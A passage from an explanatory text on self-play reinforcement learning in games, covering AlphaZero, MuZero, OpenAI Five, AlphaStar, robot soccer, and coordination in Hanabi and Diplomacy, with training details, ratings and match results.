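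A second problem is that the program learns only about the positions it reaches, so underrated moves are harder to correct than overrated ones. In the example, the search would need about 250,000 simulations before it first tried a fourth move with a probability of 0.001. With 800 simulations, it would never try the move, so the program would not learn that the move was good and would almost never play it.

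### Noise in place of dice

Without dice to vary its games, AlphaZero creates variety in two ways. One is to disturb the network's probabilities for the moves available in the current position before the search begins:

P(s, a) = (1 − ε) p(a) + ε d(a)

The random numbers d(a) add up to 1, and ε controls how much they count. In the three-move example, if ε is 0.25 and the random draw gives 0.8 to C and 0.1 to each of the other moves, C's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.275, and the search tries it on the third simulation instead of the 33rd. If C turns out to be bad, the search soon abandons it, so randomly raising a poor move's probability usually does limited harm.

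The noise comes from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random proportions. DeepMind set the distribution's parameter according to the typical number of legal moves in each game, using 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi (Japanese chess) and 0.03 for Go. A smaller value concentrates the noise on fewer moves. This was the only search setting that differed between the games.

The other source of variety is the choice of move. In the opening moves of a training game, the program picks each move at random, with probability proportional to its visits, rather than always playing the most visited one. In the example, it would play B about three times in four and A one time in five.

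Unlike dice, this randomness makes the program sometimes play inferior moves, so its value estimates describe the prospects of a weaker player. The designers therefore keep the noise small and draw moves at random mainly early in the game, which leaves later positions less explored. Trudeau and Bowling tested a remedy called Go-Exploit, which starts many training games from positions saved during earlier play or search. In Connect Four and in Go on a small 9-by-9 board, it learned more than standard AlphaZero from the same amount of training and beat it head to head. AlphaZero's own exploration therefore worked but was well short of the best available, at least in these smaller games.

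### Expert Iteration

Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber independently arrived at the same idea, which they called Expert Iteration, in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). In their account, a learner has to both plan and generalise, so search plans for one position at a time and the network learns to apply the results to positions it has not seen. They published a first version, which had no value network, after DeepMind had submitted its AlphaGo Zero paper but before that paper came out.

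They tested the method on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with an unbroken chain of pieces. The method learned from scratch and significantly outperformed a variant of REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that adjusts the policy directly from rewards. With search, the finished program also beat MoHex 1.0, an established Hex program. The comparison with REINFORCE bears directly on what search contributes to learning. The match between AlphaGo Zero and the earlier AlphaGo can't be used to determine this, because the two programs differed in too many ways.

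### How strong AlphaGo Zero became

AlphaGo Zero played millions of games against itself. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), after 36 hours it had overtaken the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, although that version had trained for several months. After three days it beat that version by 100 games to 0. After 40 days it was also stronger than AlphaGo Master, which had defeated Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. It ran on a single machine with four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while the version that played Lee used 48.

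DeepMind compared the programs on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means about ten wins for every loss. Silver and Hassabis chart the ratings of the full programs, and *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives the rating of AlphaGo Zero's network when it chose moves without search.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Crazy Stone, an earlier Go program | about 1,900 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |
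| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | about 3,100 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | about 3,700 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat Ke Jie | about 4,800 |
| AlphaGo Zero | over 5,000 |

Even after training, search therefore added about 2,000 Elo points. On the Elo scale, a gap that size implies 100,000 wins for every loss, though nobody could measure such odds in a match. The network had not learned everything the search could find, and without search AlphaGo Zero would not have beaten the version of AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol, or the stronger version called Master.

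Yet the network by itself was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which used search, human games and 176 graphics processors to beat a professional. Training had evidently taught the network much of what the searches found, so that it could play well without searching.

The benefit of search varies with the game, the network and the number of simulations. In a forum post about a small chess network, Alsakka (2026) kept the network's weights fixed to measure how much search helps during play, separately from how much it helps training. A search of 800 simulations added 286 rating points, and each further doubling added about 55, with no sign of levelling off at 12,800 simulations. Chess and Go ratings are not directly comparable.

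DeepMind also trained a network on the games of strong human players to compare with the self-play network. The imitating network was stronger at first but levelled off at about 3,500 Elo points after about 40 hours, while the self-play network continued past 4,000. A player rated 500 points higher wins about 19 games in 20. This margin is far wider than the one Tesauro found between his self-taught and imitating backgammon networks.

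Throughout training, the self-play network was worse than the other network at predicting which moves human players would make, but after about 15 hours it was better at predicting who would win the humans' games. Agreement with experts is thus a poor measure of a self-taught player's strength, since it would have ranked the better network lower.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered some human knowledge. *Learning to Play* describes how it found joseki, the standard sequences of moves in the corners of the board, and progressed from beginners' patterns to advanced ones. It favoured different joseki at different stages of its training. Silver and Hassabis add that it developed unconventional strategies of its own.

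### AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go

Go suits this kind of network particularly well. Its rules are the same all over the board, each move places one stone, and a position has the same value if the board is rotated or reflected. AlphaGo Zero used this symmetry to turn each training position into eight. Chess has none of these advantages. Pawns move in only one direction, a queen can cross the whole board in one move, and many games end in a draw.

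With AlphaZero, DeepMind tested whether the method depended on features specific to Go. AlphaZero no longer used symmetry, and it predicted the average result, counting draws, instead of the chance of winning. The company used the same algorithm and network design for chess, shogi and Go, but trained a separate network for each game.

AlphaZero also simplified the choice of opponent. In AlphaGo Zero, the best network so far generated all the training games, and a new one replaced it only after winning at least 55% of a test match. Pollack and Blair had used a similar rule. AlphaZero had no such test and always played the latest version of its network. It still kept improving, so progress in these games did not depend on the test. A program that trains mostly against its latest version can still miss weaknesses that its own games never expose, and researchers later found some in superhuman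 Go programs.

Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero started with the full rules, a representation of the board and moves that matched the grid, and the typical number of legal moves, which set the scale of the exploration noise added during search. It also had a limit on game length, based on how long games usually last, and chess and shogi games that exceeded it counted as draws. Random chess players can shuffle their pieces for a long time, so the programmers had to make sure that every game produced a result.

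Earlier chess programs had also combined self-play with search. Meep started from random weights and learned by correcting its evaluations throughout an alpha-beta search, and it beat human international masters in 13 of 15 games. Giraffe reached a comparable level with a neural network. But both relied on hand-made descriptions of the position, and neither came close to the best chess programs. AlphaZero used no such descriptions and still overtook programs that experts had refined for decades.

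DeepMind trained AlphaZero using 5,000 first-generation TPUs to generate games and 64 second-generation TPUs to update the network. Each run had 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions, or about 2.9 billion positions in total. AlphaZero played against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion; Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion; and, in Go, the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days.

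| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games of self-play | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Total training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Time to overtake an earlier program | 4 hours (Stockfish) | under 2 hours (Elmo) | 8 hours (AlphaGo Lee) |
| Result of 100 games | 28 wins, 72 draws | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | 60 wins, 40 losses |

These figures come from the first report, in 2017. The later *AlphaZero* paper (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) gives the same training times for chess and shogi but much longer ones for Go: 30 hours to overtake AlphaGo Lee and 13 days in total.

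In the chess match, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 70 million. AlphaZero's advantage came from choosing which continuations to examine and evaluating them well. During training it had also found and frequently played all 12 of the most popular human openings, although its training data included no human games.

### The dispute over the Stockfish match

The result impressed chess players, but some doubted that the match had been fair. Doggers collected their reactions in *AlphaZero Chess*, along with a detailed comment from Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors.

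Romstad first objected to the time limit, which gave each program exactly one minute per move. Stockfish's developers had put a lot of effort into getting it to recognise critical moments and spend extra time on them, an ability it could not use under a fixed limit. The version was also a year old. It ran with 64 threads (parallel streams of computation), far more than anyone had properly tested. Its hash table, which stores analysed positions so that the program need not analyse them again, was only one gigabyte, much too small for that many threads. Romstad expected a much higher share of draws under more normal conditions.

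He also called the "four hours" of learning highly misleading, given the hardware involved. With 5,000 chips generating games, four hours amounts to 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years of work for a single chip. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura thought the match itself had pitted Stockfish on something like a laptop against AlphaZero on a supercomputer. He overstated the difference, since AlphaZero played on one machine with four TPUs. But the two programs did use different kinds of processor, and there is no simple conversion between them.

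DeepMind addressed most of these points in a 1,000-game match, played in early 2018 and reported that December. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, so Stockfish could manage its own time. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Stockfish ran with the settings from its 2016 championship final: 44 threads on 44 processor cores, a 32-gigabyte hash table, and tables of perfect play for endings with up to six pieces. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839.

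Romstad was right about the draws. Their share rose from 72% in the first match to 84% in the second, and AlphaZero's score fell from 64% of the points to just over 57%. Its implied Elo lead fell from about 100 points to about 50. Since DeepMind had updated AlphaZero between the matches, the fairer conditions may not account for the whole change. The first match probably exaggerated AlphaZero's superiority, but its 155 wins to 6 losses in the second are too lopsided to attribute to luck and leave little doubt that it was the stronger program.

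*AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (Pete, 2018) reports nearly identical results in further matches against the newer Stockfish 9. AlphaZero also beat a Stockfish variant with a strong opening book, a store of prepared first moves, although the book helped Stockfish win a substantial number of games as White. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero also won when games began from common human openings or from the starting positions of the 2016 championship.

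The difference in hardware is harder to remove, but DeepMind also played games in which AlphaZero had less time than Stockfish. AlphaZero stayed ahead with a tenth of Stockfish's time, and Stockfish began to outscore it only with thirty times as much time as AlphaZero. Even if AlphaZero's processors gave it a several-fold advantage in the main match, that advantage did not decide the result. Romstad's objection still holds for training, which these games did not test, because learning chess from scratch in hours took computing resources that very few organisations had.

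## MuZero, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, from board games to video games

AlphaZero searched using the exact rules of its games, and both players could see the whole board. In 2018 and 2019, DeepMind and OpenAI built three systems that gave up some of these advantages. MuZero searched without the rules. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar played video games that hide much of the map, and they did not search. All three played extremely well, but the two video game systems depended less on self-play alone. Their designers also used intermediate rewards, randomised training conditions and, for AlphaStar, nearly a million human games.

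### How MuZero searches without the rules

AlphaZero's search used the rules to work out the position after each move, to list the legal moves there and to recognise the end of the game. MuZero, the subject of *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), uses a neural network for all of this. The network has three parts, which train together:

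- The representation function h turns recent observations into a set of numbers called a hidden state, s₀ = h(o₁, …, o_t). In Go, the observations are the last eight board positions. In Atari video games, they are the last 32 screen images and the actions that went with them.
- The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state: (r_k, s_k) = g(s_{k−1}, a_k).
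- The prediction function f does the same job as AlphaZero's network. It turns a hidden state into move probabilities and an estimate of the value: (p_k, v_k) = f(s_k).

To choose a move, MuZero applies h to the current position and then searches much as AlphaZero does. Whenever a simulation tries a new move, g supplies the next hidden state and f evaluates it. The program uses the real game to determine which moves are legal in the current position, but it doesn't check legality in predicted positions. A simulation can continue past checkmate, and the network learns in training to keep predicting the same result from there.

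The hidden state doesn't have to describe the board. In the counter game, where players take one or two counters and whoever takes the last one wins, a player facing a multiple of three always loses to good play. A hidden state could therefore record only the remainder after dividing the pile by three, which is enough to choose perfect moves but not to work out the size of the pile.

For training, MuZero takes a stretch of a recorded game, applies h to its first position and then applies g to the next five actions the program really took. At each step, it compares the network's predictions with the record:

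l = Σ_{k=0…5} [ l_r(u_{t+k}, r_k) + l_v(z_{t+k}, v_k) + l_p(π_{t+k}, p_k) ] + c‖θ‖²

Here u is the reward from the real game, z is the target for the value, and π holds the move probabilities from the search. The functions l_r, l_v and l_p measure the errors in reward, value and policy, and the last term keeps the weights small, as in AlphaZero. In board games, z is the final result and there is no reward term. In Atari, z is the points scored over the next ten steps plus the search's estimate of the points scored after that.

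Without these real results, the network's values could be consistent with each other and still be wrong. Suppose it valued every hidden state at 0.5. Every search would then value every move at 0.5, and a network trained only on the search's values would have no error to learn from. A lost game provides one, because its result differs from 0.5. MuZero therefore needs to play the real game, even though it doesn't need the rules to search.

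The learned model is also most reliable for play similar to the program's own. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) found that the model is poor at evaluating unseen policies, which limits how much search can improve on the current policy. A simulator that follows the exact rules does not have this limit. In MuZero, the network's move probabilities reduce the effect of these errors by steering the search toward actions for which the model is more accurate.

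### MuZero in board games and Atari

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, with a somewhat smaller network. Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested whether errors in the learned model would build up in searches longer than those used in training, which took about a tenth of a second per move. In Go, MuZero still matched AlphaZero, which had the exact rules, when both searched for ten seconds.

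MuZero's training on Atari games was not self-play, because the games have no opponent for a copy of the learner to play. It did keep AlphaZero's use of search to improve the policy. DeepMind tested MuZero on 57 Atari games, with scores scaled so that random play was 0% and a human tester was 100%. MuZero's median score was 2,041%, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the previous best system, and it beat R2D2 in 42 games.

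Search helped MuZero less in Atari than in Go. The benefit levelled off at about 100 simulations, perhaps because the model was less accurate in Atari. The network also played well without any search. Search still seems to have helped during training. In Ms. Pac-Man, a network of the same size trained with Q-learning, a standard method that doesn't use search, improved more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

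In Montezuma's Revenge, MuZero scored 0, while the human tester scored 4,753. Random play also scores 0 in this game, so a learner may never find a reward to learn from. R2D2 scored 2,061, which shows that a self-taught program can score points in the game.

MuZero also used 20 billion frames of experience per game, or more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames per second. A variant that repeatedly reran the search on its old games with the latest network used only 200 million frames, about 39 days of play, and reached a median of 731%. This much experience is easy to collect from a video game but much harder to collect from a physical machine.

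### OpenAI Five and rewards during the game

In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy a building in each other's base. Each player controls a "hero", who collects gold, buys items and fights, and each team can see only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), the OpenAI Five system made about 20,000 decisions in a typical game, compared with some 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go. For each decision, it had between 8,000 and 80,000 actions to choose from, depending on the hero.

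Five copies of one network controlled the five heroes. OpenAI trained the network with proximal policy optimization, which makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the value function predicted and less likely if it turned out worse, while limiting the size of each change. The system didn't use search to find better moves, so it could improve only by comparing the results of actions the network had already tried.

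OpenAI added rewards during the game because a result that arrives after 20,000 decisions gives little information about any one of them. The program received 5 for winning, 6 for destroying one of the enemy's barracks and 0.006 for each unit of gold, and lost 1 when a hero died. It subtracted the enemies' average reward from each hero's, which kept the game zero-sum. It also scaled down the intermediate rewards by 40% for every ten minutes of play, because heroes become so powerful late in the game that those minutes would otherwise have dominated training.

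Another formula decided how far the heroes shared their rewards:

r_i = (1 − τ)ρ_i + τρ̄

Here ρ_i is hero i's own reward, ρ̄ is the team's average, and τ is a setting called "team spirit". Suppose one hero receives a reward of 1 and the other four receive nothing. If τ is 0, that hero keeps the whole reward. If τ is 0.5, the hero gets 0.6 and each teammate gets 0.1, and if τ is 1, everyone gets 0.2. Low values worked better early in training, when each hero still had to learn which of its own actions were useful. OpenAI raised τ to 1 later because the goal was for the team to win.

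Intermediate rewards can lead training away from winning. A member of the OpenAI team accidentally discovered that setting 128 of the network's learned numbers to zero made it win about 55% of games against the unaltered version. Berner and colleagues believe training did not find this improvement because it raised the win rate but left the total reward about the same.

OpenAI also ran a small experiment that rewarded the network only for the result of the game. The network learned much more slowly, but it reached a rating of 155 on a scale where random play scores 0 and a hand-written program that can beat beginners scores about 100. The version that beat the world champions scored 254, and a player rated about 8 points above an opponent wins 80% of their games. The network could therefore learn to play Dota without intermediate rewards, but nobody showed that a system could reach professional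 level without them.

### Varying the opponents and the game

OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against earlier ones. The games against earlier versions were meant to prevent "strategy collapse", in which a learner gets good at beating its last version but forgets how to play against other opponents. Whenever the current version beat an earlier one, the program became less likely to select that earlier version again, so most of these games were against versions that were still hard to beat.

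OpenAI also randomised the heroes in each game, their starting strength and the items they bought. Randomisation helped, for example, with Roshan, a powerful monster that guards one spot on the map. Early versions always lost to it, so they would have learned to avoid it, and later versions would not have discovered that they had become strong enough to win. OpenAI therefore set Roshan's health at random between zero and full, so that even a weak team sometimes killed it.

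When OpenAI Five's heroes kept moving around together in one lane, the designers assigned heroes to lanes at random and penalised them for leaving, but a later comparison found little benefit from this. The training also drew on human play in one respect, because the random changes to items were based on what people usually buy for each hero.

### OpenAI Five's matches and losses

In August 2018, OpenAI Five lost both of its games against professional players at The International, Dota's world championship event. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. OpenAI attributed the improvement to eight times as much training compute. Over ten months, the system had played about 45,000 years of Dota, and OpenAI had changed the network and the game more than twenty times without restarting training. OpenAI then trained a new network from scratch in the final set-up,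 using about a fifth of the compute, and it won over 98% of its games against the old one.

OG played OpenAI Five in a restricted version of Dota. Only 17 of the game's 117 heroes were supported, and OpenAI removed the items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written rules chose the items and the order in which heroes improved their abilities, and controlled the courier that delivers purchases. The small hero pool may not have hidden a basic weakness, since training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17. But that test covered only the early stages of training, well below professional level.

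OpenAI then let the public play against the system for four days. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%, but this count includes 3,140 games that the human side abandoned. Without them, it won 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams beat it at least once, and GamesBeat reported that one team won ten games. That is nearly a quarter of its 42 losses, which suggests that this team had found a weakness it could exploit repeatedly, which the system's two wins over the champions could not have revealed.

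### Why AlphaStar started from human games

StarCraft II is usually played by two people, who gather resources, build armies and try to destroy all of each other's buildings. Each player chooses one of three "races" (Protoss, Terran and Zerg) with different units, and neither can see what the other is doing without scouting. An action specifies what to do, which units should do it and where, so there are about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step.

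DeepMind's AlphaStar learned from game results and human examples, with no intermediate rewards for gold or kills. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* why random experiments are so unlikely to discover a new strategy. A player that has learned to fight with ground units must make a long series of correct decisions to switch to aircraft, and at first it will use the aircraft badly and lose more often. Training on results alone therefore discourages the switch before the player can learn to use aircraft well.

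AlphaStar began by imitating 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. This alone gave it a rating above 84% of human players. The self-play training that followed penalized it whenever its action probabilities moved away from those of the network trained by imitation. In some games it also received extra reward for following a human player's build order, the order in which the player had built the first 20 units and buildings. These measures kept a wide range of strategies in its training games.

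### Beating the last version without improving

Many StarCraft strategies beat one another in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. The next table shows two learners playing that simpler game, both starting with rock. The first always switches to the move that beats its last version. The second picks the move with the best total score against all its earlier versions, and if two moves tie, it picks the one it did not just play.

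| Version | Trained against the last version | Trained against all earlier versions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | rock |
| 2 | paper | paper |
| 3 | scissors | paper |
| 4 | rock | scissors |
| 5 | paper | scissors |
| 6 | scissors | scissors |
| 7 | rock | rock |

Each version in the middle column beats the previous one in every game, so a chart of those results would show constant success even though version 4 is the same as version 1 and loses to version 2.

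The other learner changes more slowly. Its third version faces one rock and one paper. Paper wins one game and draws the other, while scissors wins one and loses one, so the third version also plays paper. After 303 versions, the learner's record contains 100 rocks, 101 papers and 102 scissors. An opponent facing a random choice from this record could gain almost nothing. The latest version alone is still easy to beat because it always plays the same move.

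This method is known as fictitious self-play. In StarCraft it wastes many games on old versions that the learner already beats every time. AlphaStar therefore chose past opponents according to x, its chance of beating them. One rule gave each opponent a weight of (1 − x) raised to some power, which favours the hardest opponents. Another used x(1 − x), which favours even contests and is the same expression that gave the mean squared gap for a solve rate. Suppose there are four past opponents and the power is 2:

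| Chance of beating the opponent | Equal choice | Weight (1 − x)² | Weight x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 25% | 1% | 21% |
| 50% | 25% | 23% | 58% |
| 10% | 25% | 76% | 21% |

### A league with specialised opponents

Past versions can only expose weaknesses that the learner's own history happens to exploit. DeepMind therefore trained other networks to look for new ones. Its league had twelve learners, all of which started from imitation of human play:

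- Three main agents, one for each race, were the players DeepMind wanted to improve. They spent 35% of their games on ordinary self-play and 50% on past players from the whole league. The remaining 15% went to old opponents they could no longer beat and to past exploiters.
- Three main exploiters trained only to beat the main agents. Once one of them won more than 70% of its games against all three, or ran out of time, the league kept a frozen copy as a future opponent and reset the exploiter to the imitating network.
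- Six league exploiters looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat. They too left frozen copies behind, and sometimes went back to the start.

An exploiter doesn't need to be a good all-round player. If it finds one surprise attack that beats a main agent, that agent will keep facing the attack until it learns a defence. The league produced almost 900 players over 44 days.

Vinyals and colleagues looked for rock-paper-scissors cycles in the league, in which each agent had a win rate of at least 70% against the next. They counted about three million that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 that consisted entirely of main agents. Later versions of the main agents consistently beat earlier ones.

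### What the human games and the league contributed

DeepMind measured the effect of each ingredient in smaller experiments on one map, with Protoss playing Protoss. In the table, each row from "Self-play after imitation" onward adds one ingredient to the row above it. On the rating scale, a program that never acts scores 0, and the game's built-in "very easy" and "elite" programs score 418 and 603.

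| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Self-play without human data | 149 |
| Imitation without self-play | 936 |
| Self-play after imitation | 1,020 |
| Penalty for departing from imitation | 1,400 |
| Reward for following human strategies | 1,540 |
| Main exploiters | 1,693 |
| League exploiters | 1,824 |

Without human data, self-play did not even reach the level of the very easy program. More training might have helped, since these runs were much shorter than the full training run. But even after imitation, self-play gained only 84 points until the designers made the network stay close to human play. The exploiters then added another 284 points, but because DeepMind added them last, the table doesn't show how much a league would help a learner that starts without human data.

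Another comparison kept the human data and changed only the choice of opponents. Ordinary self-play, in which the learner trained only against its latest version, gave a rating of 1,519, slightly below the 1,540 for a mixture of latest and past versions. The difference was clearer when DeepMind tested each learner against all its earlier versions. On average over training, the self-play learner won 46% of games against the past version it did worst against, compared with 71% for the learner trained on the mixture. Self-play had produced a strong player that forgot how to beat some of its old opponents.

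### AlphaStar's final ranking

DeepMind tested AlphaStar anonymously on Battle.net, StarCraft II's official online service. The final version played 30 games with each race and earned ratings of 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg. These ratings put it in Grandmaster, the highest league, and above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players in Europe. Unlike OpenAI Five, it played the full game, with a limited camera view and at most 22 actions every five seconds.

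AlphaStar was not shown to be better than the best humans. When DeepMind checked its rating method on Dario Wünsch, a professional player who worked on the project, he was rated 6,334, slightly above AlphaStar's rating with its best race. AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, so opponents had little chance to study it and prepare. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not directly measure how well AlphaStar would do against people who played it repeatedly.

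### Self-play for robots

Berner and colleagues suggested that their methods could solve any zero-sum contest between two teams if computers can simulate hundreds of thousands of copies of it at once. A physics simulator can run that many copies of a robot, but each copy only approximates the real machine. Friction, motor delays and camera images all differ somewhat, and a policy may depend on details that the simulator gets wrong.

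In September 2026, the robotics company Skild AI announced that it had trained a soccer policy this way and moved it to a humanoid robot. According to Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (2026), the policy's only goal was to score, and it played against recent versions of itself. The policy could barely walk at first, but over 140 simulated years it learned to get up after a fall, dribble past a defender, shield the ball and tackle.

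This account comes from Skild AI itself and includes videos but no match results, success rates or comparison with other ways of training. It is also unclear how much of the result came from self-play. The company presents it as further training for a "strong base model" like its S1, which learned from human data, yet describes a policy that could hardly walk at first.

Independent work makes the transfer from simulation to real robots plausible. *Playing Soccer Like Humans Do* (2026) reports that a policy trained in simulation could move, trap, dribble and kick on a real Unitree G1 humanoid without further training. But that policy learned from recordings of human soccer movements, not from self-play. *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2025) notes that robots in earlier work reacted less well and succeeded less often in the real world than in simulation.

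There is less evidence about robots that compete. In *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a contest between robot cars and ran them on real cars. They changed the states in which training begins to address the gap between simulator and reality, which improved real-world performance by 20%, but they still call transfer to the real world an open research question.

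The choice of opponents matters for robots as well. *KlaskTron* (2026) describes an open platform for physical contests, built around the tabletop game Klask. Its learner trained against past versions of itself, each 10% less likely to be chosen than the next newer one. This produced competent play, and so did choosing past versions at random. Training only against the best opponent was unstable because the learner met too few styles of play.

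## Diplomacy and Hanabi, games that need cooperation

In backgammon, Go, Dota and StarCraft, one side can gain only what the other loses. In Hanabi and Diplomacy, players need each other's help. A program can simulate and score both games exactly, but self-play in them tends to produce players that do very well with copies of themselves and much worse with anyone else, including people.

### What zero-sum games guarantee

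Two policies form a Nash equilibrium if neither player can get a better average result by changing policy alone. Suppose π₁* and π₂* are such a pair in a two-player zero-sum game, and v is player 1's average result when both players follow them. Then, for any other policy π₂ that player 2 might choose,

u₁(π₁*, π₂) ≥ u₁(π₁*, π₂*) = v

where u₁ is player 1's average result. Player 2 can't gain by abandoning π₂*, and player 1 loses only what player 2 gains. In a balanced game v is an even result, so a player who follows π₁* can't lose on average, whoever the opponent is. The even mix of moves in rock-paper-scissors is one such policy.

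Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that certain self-play algorithms will find such a policy in any finite two-player zero-sum game, given enough computing power and a large enough network. They count Dota 2 as such a game because OpenAI Five's teammates shared all their information and so acted as one player.

Now suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each must keep left or right. Both receive the number in the table:

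| | Driver 2 keeps left | Driver 2 keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 keeps left | 1 | 0 |
| Driver 1 keeps right | 0 | 1 |

A self-play learner that always keeps left scores 1 in every game with itself, as does one that always keeps right, but the two score 0 whenever they play together. Each has learned half of an equilibrium, but the inequality no longer holds because a change by driver 2 now also hurts driver 1. More training would not help, since both learners already have perfect scores and never meet a driver who does anything else. If separate training runs settle on left and right equally often, learners from different runs will average 1/2 when paired.

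### Private signals in Hanabi

Hanabi is a card game for two to five players, who share one score. The cards come in five colours and five ranks, and the team tries to build a stack of each colour in order, for a maximum of 25 points. Players can see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one or spend a token on a hint, which points out all the cards of one colour or one rank in another player's hand. Three misplayed cards end the game.

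Because hints are scarce, players do better when each hint conveys more than its literal meaning. Experienced human players achieve this with conventions they teach each other. A self-play learner can pick any convention, since its partner is a copy that will pick the same one. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to mean "play the first card from the left".

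Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, measured what happens when partners have learned different signals. They trained 12 agents with each of four methods, using four network designs and three random seeds per design. Each agent then played two-player games with a copy of itself and with the other agents trained by the same method.

| Training method | Score with itself | Score with the others |
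|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play with the extra task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The network also had to predict whether each of its cards was safe to play or discard, and this extra task tied its decisions more closely to the cards.

Agents trained with plain self-play scored close to perfect with their own copies but almost nothing with each other. In one pair, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took this to mean "play your second card". The drop can be smaller. A published self-play agent, which Hu and colleagues picked for how well it worked with others, scored 20.99 with partners that differed only in random seed.

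### How other-play removes some of the signals

Other-play changes the partner that the learner trains with. Ordinary self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest average score J(π₁, π₂). Other-play instead maximizes

E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

where φ is a randomly chosen relabeling that leaves the game unchanged. In Hanabi, swapping blue and red throughout makes no difference to the rules. So in each training game, the program shuffles the colours separately for each player. A signal that depends on one particular colour then fails, because the partner may see that colour as another.

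Hu and colleagues illustrate the idea with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one. If they choose the same lever, they both get its payoff, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine because 1 is more than 0.9, but two separately trained learners then match only one time in nine, for an average payoff of 0.11. Under other-play, a random relabeling shuffles the nine identical levers and leaves the tenth where it is. That makes the tenth worth 0.9 and each of the others 0.11, so every learner chooses the tenth.

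The method needs some such difference to work. On the narrow road, left and right are symmetrical, so other-play can't raise the average above 1/2. It also doesn't remove conventions that survive the shuffling. One of the other-play agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Ranks have a fixed order, so the program can't shuffle them. According to *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), other-play agents tend to hint a card's rank to mean that it is safe to play. People can work out this convention fairly easily.

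Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an other-play agent and one with the published self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The same self-play agent had scored 20.99 with partners trained from other seeds, so a high score with separately trained agents did not guarantee a high score with people.

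A larger test suggests that other-play is no longer the best method of its kind. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) used more than 100,000 two-player games from an online community to build partners that imitate human play. They score a game as zero if the team misplays three cards, whereas Hu and colleagues let their human players keep the points they had already scored.

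| Agent | Mean score with human-like partners |
|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, no human data | 21.04 |
| Trained to play well with an imitation of 1,858 human games | 19.41 |
| Other-play | 13.91 |
| Plain self-play | 10.16 |

Off-belief learning trains a player to interpret its partner's past moves as if a fixed policy had chosen them. That policy starts out random, so a hint at first conveys only its literal content, and the players can't begin to develop private meanings.

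So a program can learn to cooperate with human-like partners without human data, though data still helps if there is enough of it. The agent in the second row scored 22.59 when Dizdarević and colleagues gave it a model trained to imitate the players in their full collection of games. Both results come from play with programs that stand in for people, and the people those programs imitate all followed a common family of conventions.

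### Diplomacy without messages

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player wins by holding 18. Players write their orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at once. All units are equally strong, so a player usually needs a second unit to support an attack, and that unit may belong to another player. According to *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), the designers made sure that no player could win without help.

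The seven players' scores in Diplomacy always add up to the same total, so the game as a whole is zero-sum, but any two players can gain together at the expense of the rest. The guarantee for two-player zero-sum games therefore doesn't apply. Conventions matter even in the "no-press" version, where players can't send messages, because a support order works only if it exactly matches the move it supports. Two allies might be able to capture a province with either one attacking and the other supporting, but they fail if both attack or both support.

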